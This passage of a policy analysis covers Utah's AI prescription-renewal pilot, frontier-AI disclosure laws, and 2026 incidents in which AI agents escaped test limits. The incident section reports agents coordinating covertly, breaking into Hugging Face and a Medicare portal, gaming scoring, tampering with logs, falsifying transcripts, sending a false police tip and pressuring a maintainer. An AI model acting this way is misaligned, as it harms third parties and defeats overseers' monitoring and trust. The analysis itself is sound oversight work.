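Doctronic must tell the state about any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The contract also provides for customer satisfaction surveys in the third phase and a yearly review of clinical outcomes, but it does not require Doctronic to check hospital records. If someone fainted a week after renewing a blood pressure prescription, neither Doctronic nor the state might hear about it.

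### Doctors' objections

The head of Utah's medical licensing agency signed the contract, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had not known about the agreement beforehand. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the board's members learned of the pilot from the news and that 11 of them called for the state to halt it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill.

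Perrone also reports that the five people overseeing the pilot were AI specialists, none of them doctors. But clinical experts had reviewed the list of medicines before launch and persuaded the state to remove several.

One of the main disputes is over medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that a pharmacy record does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It also accepts that this information matters most for long-term illnesses, which the pilot is designed to address.

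The office nevertheless recommended against requiring full records. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would ask why if they declined. The office argued that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with limited information, and that a strict rule would shut out many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider.

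It also argued that the list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That appears to conflict with the list attached to the contract, which includes spironolactone, the heart drug from the TOPCAT trial, whose users need potassium checks. Spironolactone may have been among the drugs removed before launch, but the same memo proposes requiring blood tests for the diuretic chlorthalidone and several drugs that prevent clots, all of which were still on the list.

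The memo shows that the state's supervision found real problems. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding screening questions about bleeding for patients on anti-clotting drugs. The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The contract had preserved patients' right to sue, but the company tried to remove most of that right through these terms. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

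### The published results

In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

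Results from the first five months were published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reports that at least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of them. Doctronic also publicly cites 97% agreement.

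The higher figure counts a split between two doctors as a success for the AI. This is defensible because doctors do disagree about refills, but the figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which doctors agree with one another. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who may have been inclined to accept a recommendation the AI had already made. The state has since started an independent review.

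The AI seems to err on the side of caution, since doctors considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary. Marginal Revolution calls this appropriate for a new system, and that seems right as long as a doctor is available to take over.

The remaining 3% of recommendations, which neither doctor supported, matter more once the AI works alone. Suppose it issues 1,000 renewals a month and two doctors would both reject 30 of them. A monthly review of 5 to 10% would find about two or three of the 30. Over several months, these reviews could show whether the error rate was rising, but most of those patients would already have their pills.

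According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them in October. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

That is at most 26% of requests, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI had recommended renewal earlier in the year. The two figures may count different things, because some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list. The state would need to publish the number of people lost at each step before anyone could tell how well the service works for everyone who tries it.

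Doctronic reports no adverse events, but from fewer than 600 completed renewals. The calculation used for Zipline's flights therefore puts the upper limit on the adverse event rate at one in 200 or higher, assuming the company would hear about every harm. Doctors were still checking every renewal in July, so much of this record comes from the AI and a doctor working together.

### Was the exemption necessary?

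Utah probably did not need to relax many rules to get the evidence it has so far. A licensed doctor could have used the AI as an assistant and approved each renewal, or Doctronic could have run the system on old refill requests and compared its decisions with the doctors'. Either test would have measured how often the AI agreed with doctors. The exemption becomes essential when the AI issues renewals without a doctor's prior approval, the stage with the least published evidence.

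The sandbox did give Utah information that a regulator does not usually get from a telehealth company, including monthly counts of refusals and disagreements. Like Upstart's no-action letter, it loosened the rules on what the company could do but required more reporting than usual.

Doctronic had doctors in all 50 states before the pilot, so it could have sought a test in many places. Its choice of Utah looks like jurisdiction shopping because the state was willing to waive the rules, although the company also cited the shortage of doctors in rural Utah. If Utah had refused, Doctronic might have waited, tested with full medical review, or found another state.

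### Arguments over wider use

Supporters of sandboxes argue that rules written for human professionals can block useful products before anyone has evidence about them. Utah's office cites estimates that not taking prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals might prevent some of those deaths. The office also hopes the pilot will show whether AI shortens waits and helps people without a regular doctor. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of any benefit.

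Critics want stronger proof before the AI works alone. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that AI prescribers should meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors. The American College of Physicians (2026) has urged the licensing board to push for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* explains that under the Act, companies would remain open to civil lawsuits and would have to describe foreseeable risks. An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that a waiver would take effect automatically if an agency did not respond within 90 days, and that the White House science office could overrule an agency's refusal.

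Cruz replies that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that companies would still have to follow the same laws. But the provisions for automatic approval and White House override would weaken the agencies with the most expertise in judging a test. In Utah, the AI office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry before it can grant an agreement. The pilot shows that even with this requirement, the process may leave out the people who know most about the risks. Utah's current application process includes external reviewers, some of them members of relevant boards, and lets the state test the product itself.

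Utah has drafted a law for its 2027 session that would make some of these protections permanent. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), AI could prescribe without meaningful human review only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Checking a sample of decisions, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Doctronic's second and third phases would therefore need a sandbox agreement. Since these agreements are temporary, the draft seems to leave no way for a successful product to keep prescribing without meaningful review permanently.

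Nobody yet knows whether unsupervised renewals are as safe as ordinary ones or whether they help people stay on their medicines. The patients chose to use the service, which the office acknowledges creates an unknown bias. A randomised comparison with ordinary renewals, following both groups through pharmacy and hospital records, would answer both questions much better than agreement rates can, but the contract does not require a comparison group.

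In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The evaluators could start by following up the patients whose prescriptions Doctronic's AI has already renewed.

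## Where frontier AI models are evaluated and who sees the results

A developer can run most evaluations of a frontier model on computers anywhere and expect the same results, whereas Doctronic needed patients in Utah to find out how well its AI renews prescriptions. The evidence on a frontier model depends instead on how the company classes its use of the model (internal use, a limited preview or a public release) and which outsiders it allows to test the model.

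In an invented example, a large American developer finishes training a model in January and lets its own engineers use it. In April it gives an outside tester access. It previews the model to a few hundred invited customers in May, sells it across the United States from June, and launches it in Europe in September. Even if the model runs on the same computers throughout, the company does not have to give the American public any test results until May, or send the European Union's AI Office a report until September.

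### What developers must publish and report

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, and that companies that decline, such as Meta, must show that they comply in some other way.

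The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025). The state columns describe the duties of large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

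| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | At least 10^25, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
| What the public gets at release | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same | Same | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What the authority gets at release | No separate report | No separate report | No separate report | All relevant results, with methods and samples |
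| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same | Described in the report at release |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | In the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires |
| Outside scrutiny | Company discloses how far outsiders were involved | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with two exemptions |

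None of the state laws prescribes a particular test. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In California, the penalty for breaking the framework is up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. These rules make a company's own promises enforceable, but they give it a reason to promise only what it is sure it can do.

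The computation threshold leaves another gap. If a company found a way to train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to publish a report on that model in any of the three states. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the definition every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### Public summaries and regulators' files

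Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that California requires companies to publish their reports, while the EU requires disclosure directly to regulators. The EU reports are much more detailed. Under the EU's code, a company gives the AI Office every evaluation result relevant to the major risks, explains how it ran and scored each test, and compares the scores with human performance where it can. It must also describe how it drew out the model's abilities, because a model can look harmless if testers give it poor instructions or too little time.

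The AI Office also gets at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they are likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model did something alarming in 10% of runs, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time (0.9^5), and if it did so in 1% of runs, 95% of the time. The code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

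The public may see little of this. A company that signs the code publishes a summarised report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from it. A researcher in Paris may therefore learn more from a report that California requires than from one written for the AI Office.

California requires a company that redacts part of a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and to keep the full version for five years. But the company has to publish only summaries of its assessments, so it can avoid redacting an unfavorable result by leaving it out of the summary. The main protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

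From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and must receive unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and give the same copy to the state. The auditor judges whether the company followed the law and its own framework but does not have to repeat any evaluations, so a company could pass with weak tests if it carried them out as promised.

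A California bill would have required audits from 2030 as well. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators dropped that requirement while narrowing the bill to answer its opponents. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Moving the test rarely changes the rules

Uber avoided California's reporting rules by moving its self-driving cars to Arizona. A frontier AI developer would gain much less by moving its evaluations there. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, and the definition doesn't mention location. New York's law applies to models that anyone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company that sells to New Yorkers is covered even if it runs every test elsewhere. The EU's rules apply once a company puts a model on the European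 market.

A developer could avoid New York's law by staying out of the state, but it would lose its customers there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws form a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their best models everywhere. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, emphasizes the differences more. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both descriptions seem fair, but the differences are mostly about deadlines and paperwork, so they give companies little reason to move.

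The laws let developers choose between regimes in one limited way. A company can meet a state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule, if the state has designated that rule as equivalent or stricter. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), went further when a senator introduced it that February. It would shield developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published their own safety protocol and report, agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Developers would presumably choose the easiest option.

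### When does a preview count as a release?

Timing affects disclosure more than geography does. A large developer must publish its framework, send the state its summaries on internal use, and report critical safety incidents whether or not it has released a model. It must publish the public report on each model only when it deploys that model, which in California means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software.

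Under SB 53, giving someone access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This exception makes sense because a company would otherwise have to publish its safety results before outside testers could help produce them. But a company could abuse it by calling a large preview an evaluation to delay its report, much as Uber argued that it needed no permit because its cars required constant monitoring. SB 53 does not explain how to identify a preview's main purpose. Charging users would make it hard to defend calling the preview an evaluation, but a free trial with a feedback form would be harder to judge.

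Companies had used such labels before the law applied. In March 2025, Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public several weeks before publishing its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits. That September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was breaking its voluntary commitments through "a novel way to release new models". Under SB 53, calling a model experimental would not by itself delay the report, because people outside the company were already using the model.

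In the EU, the company must normally give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. Customers could then have the model for up to three weeks before the office receives the full results.

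### Internal use

Public disclosure rules are most lenient for models that a company uses only internally. Companies send California's emergency services office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the state must agree to the change. These summaries are confidential, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

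Legislators chose this leniency deliberately. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish these assessments, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. There are reasonable arguments for confidentiality. Publishing an assessment of an unreleased model could reveal the product to competitors or a weakness to hackers, and a company may write more frankly if only officials will read it.

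Publishing reports only on the models a company sells biases the public record, even if no one lies. Suppose a company trains five models, judges two too dangerous to sal, and keeps using those two internally. The public gets reports on the other three. Anyone who used those reports to estimate how dangerous frontier models are would leave out the two most dangerous ones. Doctors who judged antidepressants by the published trials had a similar gap in their evidence.

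Internal use can also be risky. The three state laws define catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control, which can happen before the model has any customers. Under these laws, a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's monitoring is a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. Without this exception, good testing would generate many incident reports. But the exception also means that the state learns of a worrying result from such a test only if the company includes it in the confidential summaries.

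The EU code covers the period before release unevenly. A company that signs it agrees to stop developing or using a model if the risks are unacceptable, and to report serious incidents throughout the model's life. However, the full report on a model is due only when the company puts it on the market, so a model kept off the market might never have one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must carry out the code's risk process before major deployment decisions, such as a European release or a significant update.

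### Outside testers and government institutes

Outside testers can offset a company's temptation to test its own model leniently, but only if they get enough access. Under the EU code, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, testers should get adequate computing power and documentation and, where appropriate and secure, a version of the model with few safety restrictions. The code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release.

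According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can skip outside evaluation if their model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply, or if they could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could become important if there are too few qualified evaluators for the number of new models.

The code also requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. A company normally cannot block or delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. This may prove to be one of the code's most useful provisions for the public, because it lets people outside both the company and the AI Office publish results.

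Governments began testing models through voluntary arrangements. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing of new models before release, and Britain then set up an AI Safety Institute to do it. By April 2024, Politico was reporting that most of the big developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The companies had not agreed on details such as how long testers would have or what kind of access they would get.

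The dispute eased later that year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. They published their report about four weeks after the release, so customers who started using the model on the first day had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

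The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased models. It said that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found vulnerabilities that the companies then fixed.

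Those fixes are the best evidence that voluntary access is worth having. The count of 40 evaluations does not show how many found a serious problem, whether any company delayed a release, or how much the public learned. A regulator that wants continued access also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that grant it. The FAA's test sites had the same reason when their paying customers wanted secrecy.

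Hersey noted in September 2025 that no rules required developers to share their models for evaluation, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still shared theirs with the American and British institutes. The EU code has changed this somewhat for the companies that signed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to models. The three state laws still do not require a developer to give government testers access to its models.

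Carvao wants Congress to define which models need testing, set deadlines, protect trade secrets and require some public reporting. The column quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". The EU code's 20 business days are four weeks, so the two positions are closer than they appear in the argument over bureaucracy. A few days would probably be enough to run a fixed set of questions, but not to look for dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

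Some critics think voluntary testing weakens regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use evaluations to present themselves as the technical authorities and to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They cite Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in which the company described the science of evaluation as too young for very prescriptive laws. They accept that a technique can both protect people and help a company avoid regulation.

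The companies' later conduct only partly fits this argument. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Daily Herald reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, which requires audits. But these laws largely require what the leading companies were already doing. SB 53 accepts an existing model card as the public report if it contains the required information. A careful company can therefore support such a law without changing much, and the law also binds its less careful rivals.

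### Have frontier developers moved their tests?

Frontier developers have little legal reason to move their evaluations to countries with lenient rules, and the evidence that they have done so is weak. Marwala's essay and the study of the AI Act by Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian contain little evidence of it, though neither was a systematic search for cases. A move would also be hard for outsiders to detect, since a company can rent computers in another country without shipping any equipment there.

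Delaying a European launch is a decision about where to sell a model and need not affect where the developer tests it, though such delays are sometimes taken as evidence of jurisdiction shopping. In July 2024, for instance, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable.

A delayed launch can still affect the evidence. In the example at the start of this section, American customers would use the model for three months before Europeans could buy it. Any failures in those months would give the AI Office a better record to judge, but the American customers would have borne the risk. The AI Office would be a receiving regulator with unusually good access, because the code entitles it to detailed results wherever the company ran the tests.

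The most important lenient venues for frontier models are internal use and tests whose organisers do not require every result to be published. Such tests have provided an unusually clear measurement of selective disclosure.

### Twenty-seven private entries on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators, now a company called LMArena, turn the votes into a rating for each model. They also let developers test unreleased models privately and decide afterwards which one to release.

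*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Chatbot Arena ranking before releasing its Llama 4 models. The public saw only the score of the entry Meta chose. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but the count does not depend on their opinion of Meta's models.

Testing many variants raises the top score even if none is better than the others. Each rating contains some noise, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The probability that every error is below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^27, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single error. This reaches 50% when x is about 1.95, and the highest error averages about 2.0, so the top-scoring variant would be rated about two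 standard deviations above its true level.

If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the winner's rating would be about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against the other model. That difference in quality is small, but it could lift a model past several close competitors.

Two things would reduce the error. The variants probably differed in quality, and if so, Meta was partly selecting a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing. New votes after release also dilute the lucky private votes. If the private votes made up a quarter of the final total, a 20-point error would shrink to about 5 points. Calculating the public rating only from votes cast after Meta chose a variant would remove this error completely.

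LMArena replied that any developer could submit several variants, and that a developer that chose to run more tests was not treating others unfairly. It also disputed the study's statistics and said that publishing scores for models the public could not use made no sense. Letting every developer submit several variants answers a complaint about unequal treatment but does not make the winning score more accurate. Withholding the scores of unavailable models is reasonable, but LMArena could have published the number of private entries without naming them, and readers could then have taken the selection into account.

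Meta's high-scoring variant was also an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and it changed the policy. As with Upstart's lending model, a good result for one version was weaker evidence about the version that customers got.

Chatbot Arena measures what users like rather than safety, but the same selective reporting that raises scores there could lower them on safety tests. A company that wants to show that its model cannot help build a weapon would prefer a low score. If it ran 27 equally good versions of the test and published only the lowest result, it would understate the model's ability by about two standard deviations. The state laws call for summaries of results and do not specifically require companies to report the number of attempts.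 The EU code requires all relevant results, including how scores vary across model versions and test settings, so the AI Office should be able to detect selective reporting even if the public cannot.

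## How AI evaluation incidents were disclosed in 2026

Meta's private entries on Chatbot Arena could mislead customers but did not directly affect anyone outside the test. In June and July 2026, by contrast, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, went beyond the limits of four tests and acted on other people's websites and computers. OpenAI ran two of the tests, Anthropic one, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) one.

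| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) | Philadelphia police | British test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| When the agents acted | 9 to 13 July | 19 June | 18 July | July |
| When the tester knew | 20 July | By 12 August | Over two months later | 28 July |
| When the affected party knew | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | 7 October | Unclear |
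| When the public knew | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | By 24 September | 9 October | 4 August |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Australian government | Police and Anthropic | AISI |
| Legal duty to report | Arguable | None clear | None clear | None clear |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found a place on OpenAI's network to leave each other messages and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for help with their tasks. An unreleased research model with reduced safeguards did most of this.

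According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. That was fast, although Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion five days earlier.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the evaluations, and the attack began within days. According to OpenAI, the people leading that response did not know about the message board.

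The details also came out slowly. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had made the exact dates of the attack public, but that other key dates were still missing. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed everything.

### The Medicare portal

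After the break-in, OpenAI searched its older records for other victims and found several Australian government websites. In June it had asked an internal model to research public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures and broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

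Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how the breach was disclosed from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later.

OpenAI first told someone in Australia by email, 83 days after its agent breached a Medicare portal in June. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach and then at least another 29 to send the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

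The wait did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). An early warning marked as provisional would have served Services Australia better.

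The government caused some of the delay in telling the public. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email, and officials worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, the day one of its executives appeared before lawmakers, the company conceded that it had botched its response, according to *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026).

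### The false tip and the British test

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

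Philadelphia police first learned of the false homicide tip from Anthropic, 81 days after the company's AI sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date they were told as 7 October, two days before Anthropic published its report. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, Anthropic told the police within about 19 days of discovering it.

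The British institute disclosed its incidents much more quickly. It had run a fictional hacking challenge 122 times with agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cyber Daily reports that agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times across 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

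AISI opened an investigation within an hour of discovering the activity on 28 July and told the public a week later in its *Incident Report*. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute's technical report was 35 pages long and listed five possible contributing factors. Several were the institute's own choices. It had switched off some safeguards, given the agents internet access, and not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online.

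### Would the new deadlines have shortened the delays?

California's 15-day deadline and New York's coming 72-hour one both run from when the developer learns of a critical safety incident, so neither puts a limit on how long it can take to notice one. California's SB 53 also defines these incidents narrowly. Apart from a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, it covers only three kinds of event:

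- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of the four incidents, so only the rule on deception seems relevant. The Hugging Face break-in is the incident most likely to fall under it. The agents repeatedly evaded OpenAI's restrictions, and outside investigators found that they had tried to tamper with logs. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception may not apply. But getting past a technical barrier is not necessarily deception. The law also requires a material increase in the risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute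 whether there was one.

Even if the break-in qualified, the deadlines would probably have made little difference. OpenAI disclosed it publicly two days after its first alarm, which would have met both New York's and California's deadlines. A report based on what staff saw in late May would have been due in California around 10 June, before the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face. However, one agent's messages and some unauthorised internet access would have been hard to class as a critical incident at the time.

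The deadlines look more useful for the Medicare breach, although it probably falls outside the definition because nothing published suggests that the model deceived OpenAI in that case. If the breach were covered, counting from 12 August, a report would have been due by 15 August under New York's rule and by 27 August under California's. The actual email was sent on 10 September. The report would have gone to a state office, not to Services Australia. Neither law requires a developer to notify the owner of a computer its model has broken into, and California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Incident reports under the EU's code also go to regulators.

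Australia's own disclosure law does not seem to have required disclosure of the breach. The data breach scheme requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to notify affected individuals, according to the country's privacy regulator (OAIC, 2024). It covers personal information, which OpenAI says its model did not access. The law firm Sparke Helmore discusses how Australian criminal law may apply when an AI system gains unauthorised access. A criminal offence could lead to punishment, but it would not by itself set a deadline for disclosure. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

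The false tip fits the definition of a critical incident even less well, and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may not have been trained with enough computation to count as a frontier model. If the deadlines had applied, the police might have heard up to four days earlier under California's rule and up to 16 days earlier under New York's. The state laws do not require the British institute to report because it is not a developer. Its disclosure after one week would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

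### What the outside investigators could see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces part of their report. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

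The investigators published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

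OpenAI describes broadly the same motive. It adds that the agents had misunderstood the test, because the version of the scoring program OpenAI was using did not run the check they were worried about. Breaking into another company's systems did not improve their scores.

The outside report gave the public an independent count of the agents involved. According to noze, it also showed that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. Developers rely on such records to find incidents, so a company that trusted them completely could miss some of what its agents had done.

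The investigators had good access but concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, though the first message on the board dates from 12 May and agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. They also needed an invitation from OpenAI, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel a company to hand over records after a fatal crash. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

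The British institute was better placed to investigate because it had run the test itself and could recreate the scenario and run Mythos 5 again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated but gave invalid justifications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

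The experiments weaken the excuse that the model thought nobody was real, but they took place in simulations, so they are not direct evidence of how often Mythos 5 would attack real people. They give developers a reason not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model seems to think it is in a test. Anthropic had not yet done its own analysis when it reviewed its other incidents on 9 September, five weeks after the institute's first report.

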